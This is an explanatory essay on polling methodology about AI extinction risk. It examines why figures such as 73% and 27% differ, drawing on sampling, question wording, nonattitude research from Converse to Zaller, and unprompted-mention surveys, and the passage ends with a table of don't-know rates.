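# Nonattitudes, acquiescence and question wording in polls on AI extinction risk

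## What the polls ask and what they are taken to show

Since 2023 pollsters have regularly asked the public whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, how likely that is, and how much it worries them. The answers vary widely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Three months earlier, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters in a poll by the magazine *The Argument* thought human extinction from AI was likely.

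Both figures can be right, because people can be concerned about something they think improbable, as they are when they buy fire insurance. But readers can easily mistake either figure, quoted alone, for "what the public believes" about AI and extinction, and those who saw only the 73% would picture a very different public from those who saw only the 27%. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing who answered, what they took the question to mean, and whether they had any opinion on the subject before a pollster raised it.

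### Where the polls come from

Pollsters were asking about extinction risk from AI before ChatGPT existed. In April 2015 Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44% were very or somewhat worried. By January 2023 the share had risen to 55% (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). Extinction was still a fairly minor topic in AI polling, though. In the research group AI Impacts' list of American AI polls, the neighbouring entries from that winter are about regulation, misuse, jobs and machine-written text.

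In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing the largest AI systems. More than 1,000 technology leaders signed it. In early April the commercial polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they supported such a pause, and then how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. After some criticism of the questionnaire, YouGov repeated the question that month with a new sample of 1,000 people and different preceding questions, and again got 46%. It has continued to ask the question since. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that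 concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reproduces the statement. Survey researchers have since asked respondents whether they agree with it, word for word, as in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Also in May 2023, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos ran a poll, and Business Insider reported from it that 61% of American adults believed AI to be an existential threat.

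Commercial firms still run many of these polls, and universities such as Monmouth and Quinnipiac run others. Research groups joined early, with Rethink Priorities (2023) setting out to replicate and extend the April poll within about two weeks. Organisations with a stake in policy also commission their own polls. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the institute's polling as a way to inform policymakers, media and the public, and *AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, appears on a campaign website. Sponsors choose the questions, and that choice can change the results substantially, though a sponsor's cause doesn't make a result false.

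### What people use the results for

In politics, the polls serve as evidence of public demand. On 10 September 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams published *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Six days later it published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which set the figure beside Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until rules are in place. Sanders and Casar did not unveil their bill until 23 September, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They may well have described their plans before then, but few of the 68% can have known much about the bill they were backing.

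In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) review 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. They note that American government strategy documents frequently cite survey results, and that surveys have influenced British AI policy and the strategies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The polls are also used in arguments about whether the danger is real. People who dismiss AI extinction often treat it as the preoccupation of a small circle of researchers, and a poll in which half the public is worried seems to show that ordinary people, with no theory to defend, also find the danger plausible. But it is easy to treat worry as belief without noticing. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) summarises Monmouth's result as 55% who "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat", although those respondents had said they were worried, and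 Monmouth had not asked whether AI could pose such a threat.

These two uses need different evidence. A senator who claims public demand has to show that the subject has some salience, meaning that it comes readily to people's minds and matters to them relative to other subjects. Someone arguing that ordinary people find the danger plausible doesn't need to show salience, but does need to show that respondents judged the matter for themselves. If respondents merely went along with an idea the pollster supplied, their agreement isn't independent support for it.

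### Who answers

Whether the gap between 73% and 27% could be due to chance depends on the size of the sampling error. Sampling error is the difference between a sample and the whole population that arises because the pollster happened to interview these people and not others. Pollsters express it as a margin of error, usually at 95% confidence, which means that if they drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would land within that distance of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults about AI in June and July 2026, which by this formula gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points.

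The margin Annenberg published is larger, 3.48 points, because of weighting. No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters count some respondents more than others. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, each of them counts double. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) weighted the adults in its July 2026 poll by region, gender, age, education, race, party identification and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting makes the result less precise, and pollsters measure this loss with the design effect. Annenberg's was 1.67, and multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives the published margin, apart from rounding. Weighting also can't correct for a trait the pollster hasn't measured. If people fascinated by AI are more likely to take surveys about it, weighting by age won't correct for their overrepresentation.

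A gap of 46 points is far larger than any of this, and it cannot come mainly from one pollster interviewing adults and the other registered voters.

How a pollster finds people matters more than a reader would guess from the margin of error. The organisers of a probability panel select people at random and invite them to join. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), for instance, describes a panel whose organisers give each household a known chance of selection and contact those selected by mail, email, telephone and in person. Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up, perhaps through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys. YouGov drew its April 2023 sample of 1,000 from an opt-in panel.

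In 2021, researchers gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, nearly 30,000 people in all, and checked the answers against 28 figures from government surveys and records (Pew Research Center, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*). The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for the probability panels. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who clicked "yes" whatever the question was. Eight percent of opt-in respondents, and 15% of those under 30, said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1 or 2% on the probability panels. However, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer much of a guide to accuracy. They work for a survey firm that does both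 kinds of sampling, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the question.

Polls on AI extinction disagree about which age group worries most, possibly because some use opt-in panels and others use random samples. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The Monmouth University Poll, which had telephoned a random sample that January, found the opposite pattern, with 46% of those under 35 worried and 61% of those 55 and over. Careless answers from young panel members could explain the conflict, but so could differences in wording and in how the polls reached people. Opt-in samples are least reliable for young adults, which is a reason for caution about claims that the young fear AI extinction most.

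### How a person arrives at an answer

Most of the 46 points must come from the questions, and so from how people interpret and answer them. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) gives the standard account, which divides answering into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgement from them, and fits that judgement to one of the answers on offer.

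People have the most trouble understanding a question when its subject is unfamiliar. Martin (2006) points out in *Survey Questionnaire Construction* that people who are asked a question assume they ought to be able to answer it, so many will infer a plausible meaning from the wording and context. Tourangeau and Rasinski showed this with the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before Congress. The bill was favoured by 12.5% of respondents when neutral questions came first and by 27.5% when a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, apparently because they then took it for a measure against inflation. "AI" and "extinction" are much better known than "Monetary Control Bill", but it is unclear what respondents picture when they hear the two words together.

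Survey respondents have only a few seconds to answer, so they draw on a sample of what they know about a subject. The sample favours whatever is easiest to recall, which may not be what they would consider most important on reflection. For AI, that could be a film or a silly mistake a chatbot made the day before. The Quinnipiac University Poll came out after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, so many respondents in September 2026 would have found something alarming easy to recall.

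Respondents who already hold an overall opinion can skip most of the judging and report it. Others have to weigh what they recall, and they judge by comparison. In Martin's example, respondents rate the morals of a list of public figures, and adding Mother Teresa to the list would probably lower everyone else's rating. Similarly, AI could look like a small threat next to nuclear war and a serious one next to an alien invasion.

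Respondents then have to fit their judgement to the available answers. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is small but real can give a number on the slider from 0 to 100% in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). In Quinnipiac's poll, the same person must choose between answers such as "somewhat concerned" and "not so concerned". People rarely volunteer an answer that isn't on the list, even an obvious one. Martin describes an experiment that asked about the country's most important problem just as a cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage. One in five respondents who could answer in their own words named food and energy shortages, but only one person did so among those given a fixed list without that option. Respondents may also adjust an answer at this stage to match what they said earlier or to avoid looking foolish.

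Pollsters can catch some of these problems in advance by having a few people think aloud as they answer. Patel-Syed, Becker and colleagues (2024) say in *What do you think it means?* that as few as five to ten such interviews can be informative. The four steps are a simplification, and Martin cautions that little research shows that respondents go through them in sequence. They are still a useful list of places to look for the cause when two polls disagree.

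### What makes a view a considered one

Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that the subject was probably new to most respondents, and that more work was needed to make sure the questions drew out real attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions". Survey researchers usually call such an answer a nonattitude, meaning that the person had no opinion before being asked. The opposite is a considered view, which a person has thought about, would give again later, and would keep under an equivalent wording. A pollster can't see directly which of the two an answer reflects, but can check four things.

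To check whether people held an opinion before they were asked, a pollster can first ask whether they have thought about the subject, and can make it easy to say "don't know". An opinion that someone forms on the spot may be sensible, but it can't show what the public already believed.

**It is stable over time.** Checking this requires asking the same people again. The two YouGov polls of April 2023 both came to 46%, which suggests that the total is stable, but it would also stay the same if many people changed their answers, with equal numbers moving in each direction. Unstable answers don't prove that someone has no opinion, either. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that people with a settled attitude can still answer unreliably when different memories come to mind each time.

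**It survives equivalent wordings.** Pollsters test this with a split-ballot experiment, randomly giving respondents different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the results larger than sampling error must come from the wording. Martin describes a famous case in which pollsters asked some Americans whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "forbid" them. Support for free speech was more than 20 points higher with "forbid". YouGov tested three wordings of its question on the six-month pause in the same way, and the results barely differed. The test works only if the versions are equivalent. Being concerned about a threat is different from thinking it likely, so the 73% and the 27% don't by themselves show that anyone was inconsistent.

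**It is connected to the person's other beliefs and priorities.** Tourangeau and Rasinski describe attitudes as networks of linked beliefs. In their example, activists' positions on abortion go together with their views on motherhood, sex and the roles of men and women. A considered view that AI may well end humanity should have similar links, for instance to what the person expects AI to become able to do or wants governments to do about it. In *The Argument*'s poll, Jain found that a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their two most important issues. Some of them may think that nothing can be done or that the danger is too far off to vote on, while others may hold the belief with little connection to their other beliefs and priorities.

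## Testing whether an opinion existed before the question

The best-known evidence that people answer survey questions without having an opinion comes from University of Michigan researchers, who interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. They asked the same policy questions each time, such as whether the federal government should help towns build schools or give economic aid to poorer countries. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, compared each person's answers over time. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, against the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

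Converse guessed that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept the same positions over two years. He based this on how they voted, because nobody had re-interviewed them. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate that followed, Smith (1981) considers the comparison with politicians weak, partly because the politicians had answered different questions.

People rarely changed their party loyalty between interviews, and their views on school desegregation changed less than their views on foreign aid. Their answers were least stable on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse suspected that many respondents had never thought about this question before the interview and would not think about it again until the next one.

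Converse found that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 as well as their answers in 1958 did. This counted against the explanation that answers were unsteady only because people had changed their minds. If everyone had a 35% chance of switching sides between one interview and the next, 65% would be on their original side after two years, but only 54.5% after four (42.25% who never switched and 12.25% who switched and then switched back). The 1956 answers should then have predicted the 1960 answers much less well than the 1958 answers did.

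Converse could find only two simple mixtures of people that would produce this pattern. In one, some respondents deliberately switch sides at every interview, which is absurd. In the other, which Converse called the "black and white" model, a hard core never changes its view and everyone else answers at random. This model fits the timing because people who answer at random are no more likely to have changed their answer after four years than after two.

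Converse could also test the model against the 1960 answers. Under the model, anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. Those who stayed on one side are a mix of the hard core and random answerers who happened to pick the same side twice, so their 1958 answers should predict their 1960 answers moderately well. For the question on power and housing, the model implied correlations of 0.00 and 0.47 for the two groups, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

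No other issue fitted the model so closely. Converse gives an example in which the correlations are 0.07 and 0.35, and attributes the discrepancy to a small third group who had really changed their minds. That is plausible, since events such as the Little Rock desegregation crisis gave people reasons to reconsider some of the issues. Converse had picked the power and housing issue for the first test partly because little had happened to change anyone's mind about it. But with a third group added, many models could explain the data, and Converse admits that no strict test can distinguish between them.

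Interviewers had also made it easy to opt out. According to Smith, they told respondents they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion on everything, and in 1960 they asked before each question whether the person had one. So if Converse was right, many of the people answering at random had just said they had an opinion.

Converse concluded that each issue has its own "issue public", the people who have formed a view on it. None of the eight issue publics he sketched contained a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for power and housing contained less than 20%. They overlapped only loosely, so someone who cared about racial policy might ignore foreign aid. On this view, somebody can follow politics closely and still have no opinion about AI.

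### What random answers do to a percentage

Let *s* be the share of respondents with a stable view, and suppose the rest toss a fair coin each time they are asked. Everyone in the stable group takes the same side twice, and so does half of the random group. The share who take the same side both times is therefore *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to Converse's 65% gives *s* = 30%.

Of every 65 people who gave the same answer twice, 35 did so by chance. In a third interview, half of those 35 would give a different answer, but about 17 would still appear to have firm opinions.

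Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether AI is likely to cause human extinction. Thirty of them have a stable view, and 6 of those say yes. The other 70 answer at random, and half of them, 35 people, say yes. The poll reports that 41% of the public thinks extinction is likely, though only 6% held that opinion before the pollster called.

If *s* is the share of respondents in the stable group and *p* is the share of that group who say yes, the poll result will be *sp* + (1 − *s*)/2. Random answers pull every result towards 50%, so the poll overstates rare beliefs and understates common ones. They also shrink differences between groups. If *s* is 30% for both men and women, a 40-point gap between those with real opinions would appear in the poll as a 12-point gap.

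If everyone answered at random, about half would say they were concerned, and repeated polls would give similar results. YouGov's two polls in April 2023 came close to this, with 46% concerned in both. The age gap in the second poll is some evidence that not all the answers were random. Random answers would split evenly at any age, but adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those 65 and over. Random answers can't account for most of Quinnipiac's 73%. Even if every respondent with a stable view was concerned, those respondents would have to make up at least 46% of the sample, with half of the remaining 54% adding the other 27 points.

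This assumes that the coin is fair. People with no opinion may favour one answer, for instance because they tend to agree with whatever they hear, a habit called acquiescence. If the 70 coin-tossers in the hypothetical poll said yes 60% of the time, the poll would show 48% saying yes, and at 80% it would show 62%. To learn how people answer when they have no opinion, researchers have asked about things on which nobody could have one.

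### Opinions on laws that don't exist

The most famous example has the weakest evidence. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported in the magazine *Tide* that 70% of people had chosen one of four opinions about the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had made up. The survey expert Stanley Payne drew attention to the result a few years later, and textbooks have often cited it since. But Gill's article omitted the size and make-up of the sample and how hard the interviewers had pressed for an answer. Decades later, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for documentation, found none and concluded that the story was best treated as an anecdote.

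Better-documented experiments gave lower figures. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues published a survey of the Cincinnati area in which 33% of respondents took a side on a fictitious Public Affairs Act. Smith reports that when Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but very obscure bills, the Monetary Control Act and the Agricultural Trade Act, between 26% and 31% gave an opinion. When the two teams offered a don't-know option before the question, the share giving an opinion fell to about one in ten. Bishop's team repeated the work in 1986 with similar results.

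A don't-know option has a large effect on ordinary questions too. Schuman and Presser found that it typically raised the share of don't-knows by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment, the share of Americans who declined to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative was 4.7% when the question didn't mention that they could decline, and 22.4% when it did. A pollster who leaves the option out will therefore get few don't-knows, however little people know.

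Sturgis and Smith (a different Smith) tried the experiment in Britain in *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010). Interviewers told a random half of their respondents that Parliament was considering a Monetary Control Bill and the other half that it was considering an Agricultural Trade Bill. Neither bill existed. Fifteen percent supported or opposed the first and 11% the second. These figures are much lower than the American ones, but the answer scale included "neither support nor oppose", which another fifth to a quarter of respondents chose. Many of them probably chose it to avoid saying that they had never heard of the bill.

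Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* describes a British poll in which YouGov reused the fictitious Public Affairs Act. Nine percent of respondents wanted to repeal it and 9% wanted to keep it. When YouGov told another group that some Conservative politicians had called for repeal, opposition to repeal among Labour voters rose from 11% to 24%. When the politicians were said to be Labour, only 4% of Labour voters were opposed and 19% were in favour. The subgroups were small, but the shifts are what one would expect if respondents were taking the party name as a clue.

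Bishop's team and Schuman and Presser both concluded that people were not answering at random. Bishop's team found that answers were related to party leanings, and Schuman and Presser found that they were related to confidence in the government. Respondents' remarks during the interviews suggested that they had guessed what the law was about and answered accordingly. As in Tourangeau and Rasinski's experiment, many supported the Monetary Control Act because they thought it was a measure against inflation, though Smith notes that it was about bank regulation. In Britain, Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the Agricultural Trade Bill, and Sturgis and Smith suggest that they took it for a measure to help poor countries, a topic in the news at the time.

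Nonattitudes are harder to detect than Converse's model implies if people answer from general dispositions. These dispositions tend to last, so a person could give the same answer two years later and seem to have held a settled opinion all along. The answer would also fit with the person's other beliefs. Somebody who distrusts technology companies, or who expects most things to turn out badly, might tell every pollster that they are concerned about AI ending humanity without ever having considered whether it could. Their distrust would be real, but their answer would be little evidence that ordinary people have considered this danger and found it plausible.

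Sturgis and Smith also found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a bill that didn't exist. For the Agricultural Trade Bill, each step up the scale of interest multiplied the odds of giving an opinion by about two and a half. The effect was stronger when interviewers asked about interest first, presumably because it is awkward to claim an interest in politics and then admit to having no view. People who did well on a short politics quiz were somewhat less likely to give an opinion on a fictitious bill. So pollsters can't assume that people who say they follow AI very closely are giving considered views on extinction.

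Experiments with invented laws show that willingness to answer is weak evidence of an existing opinion, and that giving people an easy way to say they have no opinion removes about two-thirds of the answers that don't reflect one. But the share of people who give opinions on invented laws can't be used as an estimate of nonattitudes in polls about AI. Nobody knows what the Public Affairs Act is, whereas most people have some idea of what AI and extinction are, and can put the two together in a few seconds.

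Letting people opt out also removes some real opinions. People say "don't know" when they are torn, and in the surveys Smith reviewed this accounted for about a third to four-fifths of the people who didn't take a side. Others have a view but prefer not to share it. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, examined a 1992 question about whether the federal government should make sure that Black and white children went to the same schools. Interviewers first asked whether people had been concerned enough about the matter to favour a side, and 35.3% opted out. Berinsky modelled the decision to answer together with the answer itself, and inferred that some opponents of integration had opted out to avoid sounding racist. Embarrassment could also affect polls on AI extinction, but it is hard to say in which direction, because some people may not want to seem frightened of a science-fiction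 scenario and others may not want to seem complacent.

A quiz on the facts can't show whether someone had an opinion before being asked. In a 1970s Gallup poll, 96% of Americans gave an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, and a quarter did not know whether it was balanced at the time. But as Smith points out, someone who objects to minimum wages on principle can oppose an increase without knowing the current rate. Similarly, a person can have a real opinion about AI and extinction without being able to explain how a language model works.

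### Blaming the question

Converse's critics thought he had blamed the public for the faults of the questions. In *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, Pierce and Rose (1974) reanalysed the same interviews and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. They distinguish between an attitude and the answers a person gives to express it. The answers can vary while the attitude stays the same, for example because of the person's mood that day, or because neither the question nor the person can specify exactly how strongly they feel. For someone mildly in favour of foreign aid, a small variation is enough to turn a yes into a no, even though their attitude hasn't changed.

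In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) went further and estimated how much error vague questions and answer categories had introduced. After correcting for this error, Achen found that nearly all of the inconsistency disappeared. Measurement error can also explain the pattern that impressed Converse, in which answers from interviews far apart agreed as well as answers from interviews close together. If each answer is a fixed attitude plus a new error, the time between interviews makes no difference.

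The critics also tested whether unstable answers were more common among people who know and care little about politics. They should be if the instability comes from people having no opinion, whereas bad questions should affect everyone. Achen found that political sophistication made almost no difference to how stable people's answers were.

Converse had anticipated some of this. He had searched the interviews for people who raised an issue such as race unprompted, and found that their answers to the standard questions on it were far more stable than other people's, almost as stable as party loyalty. Everyone had answered the same questions, so the wording can't fully explain why other people's answers were less stable. It could still be part of the explanation, since someone with strong feelings can give a steady answer even to a vague question.

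Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, reports that later researchers with better measures of political knowledge mostly took positions between the two sides. They found that less informed people give less stable answers, but that knowledge explains only some of the instability. Zaller accepts that averaging a person's answers to many related questions, so that the errors cancel out, makes the public look much more consistent. But he objects to statistical corrections that treat all instability as measurement error. If some of it comes from people with weak opinions, these corrections overstate how firm those people's views are.

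Zaller illustrates how unstable answers can be with a survey that asked the same Americans, in 1990 and again in 1992, to place themselves on a seven-point scale from fewer government services to more. Interviewers showed people the scale on a card and let them say they hadn't thought much about the issue. About 54% gave the same or a similar answer both times. Seventeen percent moved a long way along the scale, 21% gave an opinion in only one of the two years, and 7% gave none in either. More than half of those who gave no opinion in 1990 gave one in 1992. Government services such as health and education had been political issues for decades, so answers about AI extinction are unlikely to be steadier.

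### People in two minds

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that people don't have a single fixed opinion on most issues. They have a mixture of considerations, some on each side, and answer from whichever ones are uppermost in their minds at the time. Their answers can therefore change even when they have thoughts about the issue and the question is well written. Zaller imagines someone who wants public services but hates paying taxes. Around the April tax-filing deadline, this person tells an interviewer that the government should cut services. A few months later, having just seen a news report about teachers losing their jobs, the same person says the opposite.

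Zaller's account is close to what Tourangeau and Rasinski say about recall, but it also explains whose answers will be unstable. Zaller argues that people who follow politics closely pick up their own side's arguments and reject the other side's. The considerations they hold mostly point the same way, so it matters less which ones come to mind. People who pay less attention take in a more mixed set, so their answers vary more.

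Mixed considerations can also reproduce Converse's results. Imagine a yes-or-no issue on which nobody answers purely at random. Half the public leans towards yes and says yes 77% of the time, and the other half leans towards no and says no just as often. In any two interviews, 65% of people will give the same answer. Those who switch sides between the first two interviews will be unpredictable in the third, and those who don't switch will be exactly as predictable as the black and white model says. Three interviews with a two-sided question therefore can't distinguish the two accounts. Converse was right to argue in a note that the power and housing results could be explained without people who lean only part of the way, but such people would explain the results equally well.

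Telling the two apart would take more interviews. After ten, 30% of people would still have taken the same side every time under the black and white model, compared with only 8% in a public of leaners.

Converse thought that most people whose answers change between polls had no opinion to report, while Zaller and Feldman thought they had a good deal to report and the question captured only part of it. A person who finds AI useful, thinks its makers are reckless and doubts that any machine could kill everyone has thought about the subject, even if they answer "somewhat concerned" on Tuesday and "not so concerned" on Friday. The poll would still overstate how settled their view was.

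### What each account predicts for AI extinction

AI extinction, like the power and housing question, is remote from most people's daily lives, and it has been a public controversy for only a few years. If Converse is right, its issue public is small and consists largely of people who bring up AI unprompted. Their answers should be steady, while other people's should be close to random. Rewording the question shouldn't help, because Converse thought that people with no opinion would answer at random however the question was worded.

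If answers change between interviews because of measurement error, most people already have a settled sense of how dangerous AI is, and questions about being "concerned" that it "could" threaten humanity measure it badly. Asking more exact questions or averaging the answers to several questions should then make everyone's answers steadier, including those of people who pay little attention to AI. Averaging wouldn't help if answers were random, because the average of several coin tosses in one interview doesn't predict the average in the next.

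Zaller and Feldman's account predicts that when something brings one set of considerations to mind, answers will shift in that direction. Concern should rise after a widely reported AI accident, for example, and fall after a week of stories about new medicines. People asked to list their thoughts about AI would tend to mention reasons on both sides. The account also suggests that if AI became a partisan issue, attentive people would adopt their own party's arguments, and the opinions of the parties' supporters would diverge.

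YouGov's trend looks somewhat like this, with concern rising sharply among liberals and barely changing among conservatives. Neither random answers nor imprecise questions about stable attitudes can produce such a pattern. But liberals may have changed their minds after looking at the evidence, and the trend alone can't show whether they did that or followed their party's lead. If they followed their party, the rise should be largest among liberals who pay the most attention to politics, whether or not they know much about AI.

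When several versions of a question get almost the same result, as YouGov's three versions of its question on a six-month pause did, the respondents may have had firm opinions, or many of them may have been choosing at random. Smith notes that people who choose an answer blindly won't be swayed by what comes before the question, and the same should hold for small changes in its wording. To distinguish firm opinions from random choices, a pollster would have to interview the same people again and check whether they gave the same answers.

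Even that wouldn't identify people who answer from a general disposition, because they would also keep to their answers. A pollster could find them by asking a random part of the sample about a made-up danger from AI, with a technical-sounding name and the same answer scale. If nearly as many people were concerned about the made-up danger as about extinction, the extinction question would mostly measure how people feel about AI in general.

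## Looking for signs that people have thought about AI extinction

If people name AI in answer to a question that doesn't mention it, the question didn't give them the idea. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and left blank spaces for the answers. After weighting, about 9% named AI or robots. Far more named climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) or cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%).

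In 2023, YouGov had asked the British public a similar question, but let people choose up to three causes from a list. About 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted in the Rethink Priorities survey a year later. The true effect of listing AI may be larger, because nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three answers, whereas most of YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen two, which should have lowered all of YouGov's percentages. A smaller share did choose climate change from the list (38%) than named it unprompted, even though a larger share chose AI.

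The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, has been asking much the same open question since December 2022. In its early surveys, 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. The American share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the most recent survey. With 300 participants, the margin of error is about 3 points for the earliest American figure and 5 for the latest. The rise from 7% to 24% is far too large to be chance, although the rise from 12% to 15% could be.

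The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies, and may well have come across AI sooner than most Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory itself considers the method rough, because some participants don't take the questions seriously, and it trusts the trend more than the 24%. That seems right, since careless participants should affect every survey about equally.

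### Why people leave AI out

The Existential Risk Observatory counts people as aware of the danger if they mention AI and as unaware if they don't. But people can give only three answers, so someone who knows about AI may leave it out because they rank three other causes higher. The organisation accepts this but doubts that it makes much difference, because few people are seriously concerned about three other extinction dangers. People can list a danger without being seriously concerned about it, though, and in Britain about 1,300 of the 1,452 respondents named three.

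Limiting respondents to three answers also distorts comparisons between groups. Rethink Priorities found that voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to mention AI, possibly because relatively few of them had used one of their answers on climate change. The same thing may have happened in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 American citizens that offered a list of eleven dangers. Sixteen percent chose robots or AI, including 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so the result doesn't show that Republicans considered AI more dangerous than Democrats did.

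The effect is even stronger when people can choose only one cause. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 Americans in April 2023 and found that 4% thought AI the single most likely cause of extinction, while 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. At least 18% of respondents therefore gave AI a moderate chance or better but chose something else as the most likely cause.

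Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations for the gap between the 9% who named AI unprompted and the 17% who chose it from a list. Some people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible when they see it listed. Others may have thought of it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on the list made it seem acceptable. The pollster would have given the first group the idea, but would have uncovered an opinion the second group already held. A third possibility is that people knew the idea but didn't recall it in time, since it is easier to recognise an answer than to produce one.

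In the 2023 American survey, Rethink Priorities checked whether people were embarrassed to say they thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely. It also asked them what share of the population thought so, because people who hide a belief have no reason to hide that they think others hold it. If many were hiding it, their guesses should be higher than the share who admitted to the belief. The guesses were somewhat higher, with an average of 18% and a median of 13%, compared with the 9% of respondents who said extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely.

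However, as Rethink Priorities points out, people may have overestimated, or struggled with an unfamiliar kind of question. A guess can be far above 9% but at most 9 points below it, so confusion alone would tend to raise the average. Respondents also answered online, with no interviewer to embarrass them. Fear of looking silly may explain some of the missing mentions of AI, but this check gives little reason to think it explains most of them.

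People who do mention AI had the idea before the pollster asked, which a question about AI extinction can't establish. But they may not have thought about it much. Both organisations count "robots" as a mention of AI, so they would include an answer based only on a film about killer robots. Someone with two firm answers might also add AI just to fill the last space. And people can name AI as one of the three likeliest causes while thinking extinction very unlikely.

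Answers chosen from a list are weaker evidence, because some people choose options carelessly or as a joke. YouGov's American list includes two dangers that few people can take seriously, a zombie apocalypse (chosen by 3%) and an alien invasion (2%). If these figures roughly indicate how common such answers are, most of the 16% who chose AI meant it. This is less certain for adults under 30. Six percent of them chose zombies, compared with almost nobody aged 65 or over, and they were also the most likely to choose AI (21%, compared with 11% of the oldest group).

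### What a "don't know" shows

In the same poll, 10% said they didn't know which dangers were most likely to cause extinction. The other 90% may include people with no view on AI extinction, since someone can choose nuclear war and a pandemic without considering AI. When YouGov asked how much people understood the issues surrounding AI, 40% said not very much or not at all.

The share of people who answer "don't know" varies widely between questions about AI, even within one survey. The table includes figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two rounds of interviews with a probability panel. Only the top row is about extinction.

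| Poll | Question | "Don't know" or "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | Most likely causes of human extinction | 10% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Whether AI's benefits to society outweigh its drawbacks | 19% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI's effect on international peace and security | 23% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Positive or negative feelings about AI | 3% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Whether to pause some AI research | 4% |
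| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Whether a federal agency should regulate AI | 9% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | AI's effect on the US over the next ten years | 9% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Whether government has regulated AI too little or too much | 1% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Whether federal or state government should take the lead | 33% |

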